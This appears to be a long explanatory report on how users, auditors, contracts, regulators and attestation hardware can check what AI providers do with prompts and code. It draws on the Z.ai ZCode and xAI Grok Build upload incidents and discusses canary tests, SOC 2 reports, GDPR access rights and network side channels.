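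Banaei and colleagues also confirm part of the older warning. After the insertions, training on other papers raised the probability of arXiv papers the model had never seen by more than insertion raised the probability of the inserted papers. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly declared the papers part of the training data more than 99.9% of the time. The good results for groups don't answer Zhang and colleagues' main point either, because Banaei and colleagues chose the documents at random and controlled the training. An outsider testing a commercial model does neither, unless they plant the text.

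### How a canary test works

Planting the text solves the problem of the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues credit the method to earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others, and show why it is sound. Before the model trains, the tester writes a list of N candidate strings, draws one at random and puts only that one where the provider might collect it. Later, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each string on the list and ranks the strings by that probability.

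If the model was not trained on the planted string, its ranking of the candidates does not depend on which one the tester drew. The planted string is equally likely to be any of the N strings on the list, so the chance that it ranks k-th or better is at most k/N. This holds even if the model scores some candidates higher than others, because the tester was just as likely to draw a low-scoring one.

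Take a list of 1,000 account references and a user who mentions one of them in several chats. If that reference comes first in a later model, the chance of such a result without training is 1/1,000, or 0.001. Researchers often express the rank as exposure:

exposure = log2(N) − log2(rank)

| Rank among 1,000 | Chance of ranking this high without training | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
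| 10 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Each extra unit of exposure halves the chance of getting the result by luck. Exposures of 1 or 2 are unremarkable, since the average without any training is about 1.4. A longer list allows a stronger result, since the chance of ranking first among a million strings by luck would be one in a million.

Several weak results can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a tester plants 20 canaries, each drawn at random from its own list. Without training, about two of them should rank in the top tenth of their lists. The chance that eight or more would do so is about 0.0004, so that result would suggest training even if no canary ranked first.

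The guarantee holds only if the tester runs the test carefully. The planted string must not appear anywhere else, such as on a public web page, or a positive result would not show that the model learned it from the chats. The tester also has to run the comparison through an account that the provider does not train on, because otherwise the unused candidates would enter the next model's training data too. Someone who repeats the test on 20 successive models and reports only the best result has up to a 2% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.1%.

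### Why the test rarely works on a hosted model

To rank the strings, the tester needs the probability the model assigns to each one. Anyone can compute this for a model with public weights, but providers of hosted models rarely return it. The tester can still ask a hosted model to complete the sentence that contained the canary. If the canary was nine random digits, the chance of guessing all nine is one in a billion per attempt, or about one in a million over 1,000 attempts. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of extraction as sound evidence if the prompt doesn't contain the answer. However, extraction works only if the model has memorised the string almost perfectly, while a ranking can detect weaker memorisation.

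A string that appears only once in the training data may leave no detectable trace. In the experiment with OLMo, documents added early in one stage of training kept at most 21% of their initial gain by the end of that stage. Further training to turn the model into a chat assistant reduced the effect much less, leaving 89% of it on average. Repeating a document makes it easier to detect. The test caught 6% of scientific papers after one insertion, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure after the first rests on only about 100 pairs. Banaei and colleagues left random tokens and other artificial text out of their main results because scores for such text varied so much between training runs.

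Filters may also remove the canary before training. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. A nine-digit number looks like something such a filter should catch. The provider could then train on the rest of the conversation without the canary, so a better filter would make the test less informative about training.

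A canary does not have to look random, because the test's guarantee comes from choosing it at random. A user could mention a tortoise, randomly picking one of ten names, one of ten favourite foods and one of ten birthplaces. This gives 1,000 equally likely stories, none containing anything that a filter would be expected to remove. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops a similar idea for owners of copyrighted text. It requires that human readers not notice the planted passage and that the test keep a fixed false-positive rate, so that a court could accept the result. The drawback of ordinary wording is that a model may already assign a fairly high probability to some of the stories, which makes the planted one harder to detect.

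A test that finds nothing is therefore almost uninformative. The provider may have kept its promise, or it may have trained on other chats, filtered out the string, or used the conversation to train a safety classifier that the public can't query. A model trained on the conversation may also not be out yet. At the pace Anthropic described in 2025, a model that begins development this month would come out in 2028.

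A tester can learn more from a canary's absence by adding a control. One canary goes into an account that allows training, and another, drawn from a different list, goes into an account that has opted out. If only the first turns up in a later model, the opt-out has probably made a difference, though a single pair would be weak evidence. If the second turns up, the provider should explain why. If neither does, the tester still doesn't know whether the opt-out works.

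## Audits, contracts and regulators' access

Only the provider's own systems record whether staff read a chat or whether a backup still holds it. Accountants, business customers and regulators can see some of those records, but often only the ones the company has prepared for them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that buy AI services often ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standard, and a licensed accounting firm, which the provider chooses and pays, does the examination. The provider also decides much of what the firm examines. Its managers write the description of the system, including which products belong to it. The report must cover security, and the managers choose which of the other four categories to add: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A provider can therefore have a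 clean report that leaves out its consumer app, or one that leaves out privacy, which covers notice, consent and collecting no more personal data than necessary.

A provider's managers also design its controls. For example, a provider that promises to delete logs after 30 days might run a nightly program that removes older logs and alerts an engineer if it fails. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three months to a year.

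The accountants may examine only the configuration and one run of an automated control, since the same code should do the same thing every night. For steps that depend on people, they test a sample. If a manager has to approve each employee request to open stored conversations, for example, the accountants might pick 25 requests from the year and look for the approvals. If 2% of all requests had gone through without approval, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 60% of the time. If the accountants find no failures, a failure rate of up to about 11% is still plausible, by the same formula as for the clean runs of Grok Build. If an employee bypassed the request system, that access might not be on the list from which the accountants drew the sample.

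None of this shows that the provider didn't log a given prompt. The accountants test the deletion program on the log store that the managers described, but they don't send a prompt and then search the company's storage for it. If an engineer had turned on extra logging to trace a fault, and those logs went somewhere else, the program could run correctly every night without deleting the copy of the prompt in them.

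A SOC 2 examination might not have caught the Grok Build uploads. A company can store customers' repositories and still meet the security criteria if it encrypts them and restricts who can open them. If the examination had also covered privacy, the accountants would have had reason to ask whether users knew the company had their repositories.

Only the provider, its customers and others who know enough about the system to interpret it may use a SOC 2 report, and providers usually ask for a confidentiality agreement before sharing it. A personal subscriber is unlikely to see it, and a researcher who obtained a copy probably couldn't publish it. Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a short version without the individual tests and results.

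The full report is still worth reading for a corporate buyer. It lists the products examined and the failures the accountants found, and it may disclose that the controls of the AI provider's cloud host were left to a separate report.

### ISO certificates, and doubts about the checkers

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a certification body examines whether the company has a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and correcting faults. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. ISO/IEC 27701 covers privacy in the same way, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. Anyone may see the certificate, but it doesn't include test results, and its scope can be as narrow as one department. A buyer learns more about a particular control from a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but members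 of the public learn little from either document.

Audits depend on the care of the auditors. In March 2026 TechCrunch reported that an anonymous author had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of giving customers fabricated evidence and using auditors who approved reports without real scrutiny. Delve denied the accusation and said that independent auditors issue the reports. The accusation concerns one supplier to mostly young companies and is not evidence against the large AI providers' reports, but it gives buyers a reason to look up the firm that signed a report, which many never do.

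### Who checked the deletion at Z.ai

Deletion is a good test of what inspectors can establish, because users cannot observe it. After ferstar found the ZCode uploads from traces on his laptop, Z.ai brought in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company.

According to the statement Z.ai published on 21 September, CAICT confirmed that the Alibaba storage bucket `zcode-prod` held no data, and NSFOCUS confirmed that the bucket and all its files had been deleted.

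If the summary is accurate, this is useful evidence, because two organisations with reputations of their own looked at the storage area and found no repositories. Outsiders may be able to repeat part of NSFOCUS's check, since storage services generally return different responses for a nonexistent bucket and a private one.

But Z.ai invited the two bodies after it had finished its changes, so neither could count what had been in the bucket before it was emptied. 吕 (2026), in *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai, writes that the finding shows the state of the storage after the clean-up, but not what was transferred earlier, who had access or whether anyone decrypted it.

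Z.ai said on 18 September that it had always destroyed uploads as soon as a wiki page was ready. If so, there should have been almost nothing left to delete. *Zhipu’s ZCode deletes data and announces compensation after data upload controversy* (Wu, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced ten days later that it had deleted all the cloud data involved in the incident. The statements could both be true if the bucket was already empty and "deleted" refers to the earlier routine deletions. But ZCode also took snapshots before ordinary prompts, when no wiki page was due, and Z.ai has not explained what would have deleted those.

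The findings also mention only one bucket. To write a wiki page, Z.ai's server had to fetch the archive, decrypt it and pass code to a model, and each step could leave a temporary file or a log entry somewhere else. Cloud storage services can also keep older versions of files or automatically copy a bucket to another region. The bucket's settings would have shown whether Z.ai used these features, but they disappeared with the bucket unless someone had saved them.

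An earlier inspection could have revealed much more. Alibaba's storage notified Z.ai each time an archive arrived, so Z.ai may have a list of arrivals. By comparing it with a list of deletions, an inspector could count the affected projects, a number Z.ai has not published, and work out how long each archive was stored. If access logging was on, the inspector could also see who had read the files; otherwise, nobody can find that out.

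Z.ai could also have destroyed its private key in front of a witness, which would have made any encrypted archive left in a backup unreadable. Copies that the server had already decrypted would have survived. The published findings do not mention the private key.

People whose code was in the bucket wanted it deleted at once, but deleting it quickly also removed evidence that users wanted kept. A company can satisfy both wishes by recording each file's name, size, owner and arrival time before deleting its contents.

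According to Stan, Z.ai promised a full assessment report. It also promised monthly security audits of the code from then on, according to 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*. On 24 September TechNode noted that the full audit reports were still undisclosed. Without them, readers can't tell what access the two bodies had, how long they spent, or whether they looked beyond `zcode-prod`.

NSFOCUS may also not be fully independent of Z.ai. NSFOCUS's technical report on its own security product describes the product's "deep integration" with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model, and the company has since tested the product with GLM-5.3. This doesn't make its finding wrong, and a false finding would harm a security firm. But a company that builds on Z.ai's models is not the most independent source available, and Z.ai's summary does not mention the connection.

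### xAI's pledge

xAI offered less. After Musk's pledge to delete the Grok Build uploads, Axios put "wipes customer data" in its headline, but the article describes only a promise. Two days after the pledge, xAI said it was deleting the coding data it had retained, as CyberInsider reported.

There was no public confirmation that xAI had completed the deletion it promised. cereblab added a note on 14 July that the deletion was "not yet confirmed complete", and the note was still there a month later. TNW reported that no independent audit had confirmed it. xAI may well have done what it promised, but its users can't confirm this from public information.

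| Question | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the uploads stop? | Yes. ferstar and the outside bodies found the upload path gone from version 3.14.0 | Yes. cereblab recorded none after xAI changed its server-side flag |
| Is the main storage area empty? | Yes, according to Z.ai's summary of two outside checks | xAI promised to empty it |
| Were there copies elsewhere? | Not addressed | Not addressed |
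| Did anyone open the files? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### What a contract adds

Business customers have a contract with the provider, so they can do more than read its statements. When a company uses an AI service to handle personal data covered by the GDPR, the law requires a data processing agreement with the provider. The provider must agree to use the data only on the customer's instructions, keep it secure, bring in other companies only with the customer's authorisation, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also give the customer the information needed to show its own compliance, and "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections".

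Read literally, a customer's right to audit its provider would let a dentist's office inspect a data centre. Providers usually narrow this right in the contract. They offer a SOC 2 report first and allow an inspection only if the report doesn't answer the customer's question. The customer must give notice and pay for the inspection, and can seldom inspect more than once a year. These limits are partly reasonable, because a provider with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect, and an inspector working for one customer could see another's data. In practice, a bank may get its own inspection, but a small firm gets only the SOC 2 report.

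Customers typically receive a certificate when their data is deleted. The European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad require the recipient to certify the deletion. The certificate is a signed statement about a specific customer's data, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from the company that did the deleting. If the statement is false, the customer has a much easier case than a user who relied on a post on X.

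The customer's remedies are weaker than the provider's obligations. A customer can end the contract and sue for losses, but software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at around the fees of the past year. Under such a cap, a firm that paid $20,000 for a coding tool could recover only about that much if its source code leaked, even if its product was worth far more. The firm would also have to prove that the provider broke the agreement, usually with evidence that the provider holds. People whose data the customer passed on, such as a law firm's clients, are not parties to the contract, but the GDPR lets them claim compensation separately if they can show that they suffered damage.

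Terms also change. Under the GDPR, a provider with general permission to use subcontractors must tell the customer before adding or replacing one, so that the customer can object. Whether a provider can make other changes depends on the contract's wording. Signed zero data retention agreements did not exempt customers from Anthropic's 30-day rule for its newest models. A buyer who wants protection against such changes has to negotiate a clause that covers future models, or a right to leave without penalty when the terms get worse.

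Z.ai's response to the ZCode affair shows how much such a clause can leave out. On 20 September, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper, it announced an option under which its model platform would not store users' prompts and outputs. Any user could apply, whereas providers usually restrict such options to approved business customers. But the option excludes batch jobs and uploaded files, and Z.ai may still keep data for 30 days or longer where the law requires it or to investigate suspected abuse. The start date and scope depend on the platform's confirmation, which a customer would need in writing to have something to enforce.

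### Asking for one's own data

Under the GDPR, even people without such a contract can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They can also ask why the company uses the data, where the data came from, who received it and how long the company will keep it. The company normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two more months for complex requests, and the first copy is free.

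The right of access covers more than the data chatbot users can export from their settings. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S was entitled to learn when and why staff had consulted his data, though not normally the employees' names. By the same reasoning, a ChatGPT or Claude user in the EU could ask when and why a reviewer opened their conversations. Few other methods legally oblige a provider to say whether people have read a user's conversations.

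Two people who used their right of access with OpenAI received incomplete answers, according to their complaints. Łukasz Olejnik, a Polish security and privacy researcher, asked the company what it did with his personal data and complained to Poland's data protection authority in August 2023. His complaint said OpenAI had replied without explaining how it used the data to train its models. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and according to noyb it did not disclose what data it had processed, where the data came from or who had received it.

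Both accounts come from the people who complained, and both concern what a model had learned from the internet. A request for stored chats should be simpler, since the provider can look them up by account, but it may not reach copies that have been separated from the account. A company that can no longer tell whose data it holds doesn't have to re-identify people to answer their requests, unless they supply information that makes it possible. Someone who allowed training may therefore get a complete copy of their chat history but nothing about the de-identified versions.

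Regulators disagree about whether people's right to ask about their data covers the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can ask about prompts and outputs but not about the model's weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's national authorities together, concluded later that year that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. Even when a model is not anonymous, its provider has no practical way to search billions of weights for one person's data.

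A false or incomplete answer is also hard to detect. Users can compare it with chats they remember or a canary they planted, and complain to a regulator if something is missing. But they cannot know about a log that the provider left out.

### What regulators found

A South Korean investigation of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, established more than outside testing could. In early 2025, security researchers recorded DeepSeek's app contacting servers of Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. In April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The commission also found that the data sent to Volcano Engine included the text of prompts.

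A traffic recording could have shown some of that. DeepSeek explained the transfers only because the commission could demand an explanation. It told the commission that it had used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed. Downloads of the app in South Korea, which DeepSeek had suspended in February, resumed at the end of April. The destruction is as hard to confirm as it was at Z.ai, because another company held the copies in another country.

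Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has had less success, though it is one of Europe's most active regulators. It began investigating OpenAI in March 2023, after a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent with users, and had failed to notify it of the fault. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The investigation did lead to changes in ChatGPT's notices and controls.

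Regulators' access is also limited when a company denies that the law applies to it. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected, from which sources and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order gave DeepSeek a reason to stay out of Italy, but the company did not answer the questions.

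In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Most of the questions are about children's safety, but one is about how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The companies have to answer. The FTC can use this power for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, but such studies are slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

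In March 2026, the FTC also brought a case against the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, alleging that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy in 2014 by giving nearly three million users' photos to an outside company, which press reports identified as the AI firm Clarifai. The companies settled without a fine and agreed not to misrepresent their data practices.

### Whether contracts and reputation are enough

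That record gives reason to doubt whether regulators are needed at all. xAI and Z.ai both stopped their uploads within days of the discovery. Some companies stopped using ZCode, according to Wu, and Z.ai gave paying users four extra resets of their weekly quota and set aside 100,000 free packages of 100 million tokens each. Anthropic relaxed its retention rule after large customers refused to accept it. No authority forced any of these changes. Providers want business customers, who read contracts and can leave, and consumers may benefit when a provider fixes a product that both groups use.

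This argument is strong on how companies behave once they are caught, but much weaker on how they get caught. The Chinese outlet 全天候科技 observed that individuals found problems like those at xAI and Z.ai, while regulators and security audits did not. If ZCode's archive had been 3 MB instead of 313 MB, ferstar would probably not have noticed it, and the market would have had nothing to react to.

A convincing response also does more for a company's reputation than a complete one. Z.ai compensated users whether or not ZCode had uploaded their code, and xAI never had to say how many people were affected. A firm suing either company would need to know what the company had taken from it. 吕 reports that Chengming Technology, before withdrawing its complaint against Z.ai, asked for a list of the uploaded content and proof of deletion, and asked whether the data had crossed a border. Most ZCode users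 had no contractual right to any of this information.

Liability would work better if customers could get that evidence without a lawsuit. A contract could require the provider to log every file it receives outside the model channel and to give the customer their part of the log on request. Large buyers have the bargaining power to ask for this, but people on personal plans accept the terms as written, so only a regulator or a new law could impose the same duty on their behalf.

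## Servers that outsiders can check, and models run locally

People on personal plans can't negotiate a logging clause or send an inspector to a data centre, but a few companies have built servers that give users another kind of evidence, called remote attestation. The server's processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and the user's device checks the statement before sending anything. That software determines whether a prompt ends up in a log that staff can open, which outsiders can hardly check in any other way.

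### How remote attestation works

TLS encrypts a prompt on its way to the server, but the server must hold the readable text in memory while the model processes it. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested "Trusted Execution Environment". This is an isolated part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the protection should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system underneath. But isolation alone doesn't help remote users, because they can't tell an isolated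 server from an ordinary one. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, therefore describes confidential computing in terms of two elements, the isolated environment and the attestation that lets a remote user check it.

The process starts when the server boots. Before each piece of software runs, the system computes its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that cereblab published for Grok Build, and adds it to a running value called the measurement:

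new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(next component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The firmware goes in first, then the operating system, then the program that runs the model. If the provider changes any component, or the order in which the components load, the final value changes.

The server then creates a pair of keys inside the isolated environment, and the private key never leaves it. The processor uses its own signing key, certified by the chip's manufacturer, to sign a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. The statement can also include a random number chosen by the user's device, so that the server can't reuse a statement from when it ran different software.

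The user's device checks the certificate and the signature, then looks for the measurement in a public list of released builds. If the measurement is listed, the device encrypts the prompt to the public key in the statement. Otherwise, it sends nothing. Only software inside the isolated environment can decrypt the prompt, so the provider's other machines can pass it along but can't read it.

The public list matters as much as the hardware. A measurement is only a string of characters until the company publishes the build that produces it, which researchers can then examine. The list also has to be a transparency log, where a company can add entries but can't quietly remove them. Otherwise the company could approve a special build for one user, then delete the entry. When a user connects to a well-run attested server, their device checks for every request that the server's software matches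 a published build. Nobody could do the same for Grok Build by matching the installed program to its published source.

### The systems from Apple, Google and Meta

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Apple publishes every production build to a transparency log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Apple also released a virtual research environment in which researchers can run and test the server software on a Mac. The company offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

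Apple says that the servers keep nothing after answering and that its engineers cannot log in remotely to look at requests. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a tampered server. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to study compiled programs for much of the system, as ferstar did with ZCode.

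Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for some Pixel phone features. It published a technical description and had the security firm NCC Group review the design. NCC Group found that timing could weaken the relay that hides users' IP addresses, a risk Google considered low. It also concluded that the design greatly limits the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The design therefore protects people well against a rogue employee or an intruder, but less well against Google itself.

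WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta can't read them on its ordinary servers. Meta built Private Processing to let AI features work on those messages, for example to summarise unread ones. In its technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, Meta writes that attestation allows others to verify the isolated environment. It also describes attestation as a way to enforce "purpose limitation", because code that could use the messages for something else would have a different measurement. WhatsApp checks the measurement against a log kept by another company.

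These systems mostly support particular features on particular devices, not general-purpose chatbots. Unmitigated Risk names one exception, Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal. Confer does all its processing in an isolated environment that users' devices can check. Some business suppliers offer the same kind of check. Cohere, for example, lets customers verify the environment before sending it data.

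### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies the code but doesn't guarantee that the code is harmless. A provider could publish a build that saves every prompt to a disk, and the attestation would still be valid. Users are protected only if someone reads the build and would warn them of a problem. Reviewers must also repeat the work whenever the provider updates the software, which can happen every few weeks.

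A setting can change what a program does without any change to its code, as xAI's server-side flag did with Grok Build. Attestation lets outsiders check only what the processor measures, so if a server downloads a setting after the measurement, the provider can change the server's behaviour without changing the measurement. The security firm Trail of Bits found serious flaws of this type when it reviewed Meta's system before launch, including settings that the server loaded without measuring them. Meta fixed the flaws.

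The user's device must also check the server. In WhatsApp and on the iPhone, the same company runs the server and writes the software that checks it, and users would see no difference if that software skipped the check. Researchers can test for this by offering the software a server with an unlisted measurement and seeing whether it connects.

Physical attacks are a more basic problem. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers and fairly cheap equipment defeated the memory protection of current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they obtained keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker produce a valid attestation for an unprotected server. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks, which matters here because the provider or its cloud host has the servers in its own building. Still, such an attack would take deliberate effort and be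 hard to carry out unnoticed on thousands of machines, whereas one engineer can turn on an extra log on an ordinary server in a few minutes.

Buyers also need to ask whether the isolation protects their data, the provider's model, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the two in a joint paper on confidential inference. A product that uses the hardware only to keep thieves from copying the model's weights may give customers no new way to check what happens to their prompts.

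### Safety monitoring without stored prompts

Apple's servers can delete each request after answering it. OpenAI and Anthropic need a record of earlier requests to detect misuse spread across many of them. In the designs they announced in 2026, the customer keeps that record and the provider's software examines it.

OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. It is for business customers of the API and doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. For customers with zero data retention, prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.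 Customers can share the relevant content when they appeal.

This covers only what OpenAI's staff can see, not what its software can read. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that monitoring software has to unlock data to scan it, wherever the data is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how this would work, published its criteria for unsafe use or released an independent audit of its design. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists the white paper among its references, with a publication date of 22 September.

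OpenAI's documentation now uses the name "Private Safety Processing" for two different arrangements. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires customer-controlled storage. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off", is for customers whose ZDR OpenAI has withdrawn for a particular model, and it keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. In August, OpenAI described an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that only the customer holds. The documentation does not specify whose keys encrypt the Private Retention logs, so Private Retention may not be the option described in August. For one interface, the documentation adds that OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review under Private Retention.

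Customer-controlled storage lets customers check when their data is read, because cloud storage services can log every read and key-management services can log every use of a key. A bank could count how often the monitoring software opened its records, and could withdraw the key to stop it. But these logs don't show what happened to the text after the software decrypted it. The software might send OpenAI a category and a severity, or the whole conversation.

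The customer could settle that only by recording everything the monitoring software sends, or by receiving an attestation of its code along with the published builds. OpenAI promises neither in its announcement or API documentation, and a customer without them has to trust OpenAI. The prompt also still passes through OpenAI's model servers in readable form, and customer-controlled storage doesn't help the customer check the original ZDR promise that those servers don't keep a copy.

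OpenAI is at least considering attestation. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about privacy and safety monitoring in the cloud, Tetali argues that encryption, isolated hardware and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on this, and lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Appeals are hard because an employee who can't read the conversation can't easily judge whether the software flagged it by mistake.

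Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is similar. Customers who keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage can also encrypt it with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and send flags to those customers' staff.

The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options, so a company that has signed up for the system may not have all of its protections. Clients who want to know can ask about each one. Anthropic says that "no human review by Anthropic employees is required", which doesn't rule such a review out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group of large financial institutions helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to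 look". The announcement doesn't state those conditions or whether Anthropic receives a copy of the flags, and it offers no attestation of the monitoring software.

Willing suggests that buyers ask whether the provider retains metadata, telemetry and safety signals. This matters for OpenAI's system because a record that a law firm triggered three severe cyberattack alerts in one week could be sensitive even if it included none of the firm's prompts.

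### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even a perfectly private server can't hide the pattern of a conversation from someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or whoever runs the office Wi-Fi. Encryption hides what each packet contains, but not its size, direction or timing.

Chatbots reveal more than most websites because they stream their answers as they produce them. If a provider sends one token per packet with 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 103, 107 and 104 bytes contain tokens of three, seven and four characters. Many phrases fit that pattern, but a model trained on chatbot answers can guess the likely ones. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of research on hosted models, Weiss and colleagues used this method on commercial assistants' traffic to reconstruct 29% of the responses and infer the topic of 55%. After the attack became public in 2024,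 OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare began adding filler of random length to their packets.

Filler doesn't remove differences in timing or answer length. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much an onlooker can learn from packet sizes, directions and timing together. They ran ten downloadable models on their own server and wrote ten prompts for each of six categories, including code generation and mathematical reasoning. They submitted each prompt 100 times to every model and recorded all 60,000 conversations. They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as contract analysis and clinical reasoning, and trained a program to classify the recordings.

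| What the onlooker tries to identify | Options | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% |
| The category of the prompt | 6 | 17% | 76.7% |
| The task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% |

The first result matters least to users, because a real onlooker can usually see which company's server a user is connected to, a detail the benchmark left out. The other two results concern what people are doing. The agents' tasks were still recognisable even when the onlooker saw only one agent's traffic.

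The test conditions favoured the observer. The classifier was given every possible answer in advance, along with the start and end of each conversation. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic before it crossed the internet, where delays blur the timing. Ten prompts are a small sample of a whole category, and all the agents used the same small model.

Rare topics are also much harder to find than the accuracy suggests. If one conversation in 1,000 belongs to the category an onlooker wants to find, and the classifier spreads its mistakes evenly over the other categories, then out of 100,000 conversations it would correctly flag about 77 and wrongly flag about 4,700 (4.7% of those outside the category). The method is therefore poor for searching a whole population. It is more dangerous to a single person whose traffic someone records for months, because weak evidence from many conversations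 adds up.

Attestation doesn't help with this, because packets sent to an attested server have the same sizes and timing as those sent to any other server. A provider could send packets of equal size at regular intervals, but answers would arrive more slowly and use more bandwidth.

Other customers of the same provider may also be able to learn about a user's prompts. With prompt caching, a second prompt with the same opening gets a faster answer. If users share the cache, an attacker can guess what someone else sent, one token at a time, and confirm each guess by the speed of the reply. *From Models to Services* cites an audit by Gu and colleagues, who tested 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of those shared the cache across users. The attack only confirms guesses, so it works best on text with a predictable format. Providers can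 prevent it by giving each customer a separate cache.

### Running the model on one's own machine

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, their conversations create no network traffic for an onlooker to analyse, and no company needs to receive a copy that it could keep, read or train on.

The main drawback of running a model locally is reduced capability. A model's weights take up roughly the number of parameters times the space used for each. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the nine billion parameters of Qwen 3.5 9B need about 4.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GB. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest models only as hosted models, so better hardware doesn't close the whole gap. The loss is small for summarising a letter or sorting notes, and much larger for a long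 coding task, where a weaker model's mistakes build on one another.

Some people rent a server to run a larger downloadable model, or use a company that hosts one. The prompt then leaves the user's computer, and the host acts as the provider, under its own terms. The companies that OpenRouter dropped over leaked prompts were hosts of this kind.

Another compromise is to use a small local model to mask personal information in text before sending it to a hosted model. OpenAI released one such model, Privacy Filter, for download in April 2026. As with de-identified chats, the remaining text may still identify someone, and the hosted model receives anything the filter misses.

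Software used with a local model may still send data to outside servers. Codex, for example, has a setting for usage metrics that is separate from the choice of model. Programs that run local models may also offer hosted ones. Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home, lists models on its own servers next to the downloadable ones, and a user who picks a hosted model sends their prompts to those servers.

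The easiest way to test whether a model runs locally is to disconnect the computer from the internet and ask the model a question. If it answers, it runs locally. The client could still save data and upload it when the connection returns, much as ZCode tried hundreds of times to upload one archive.

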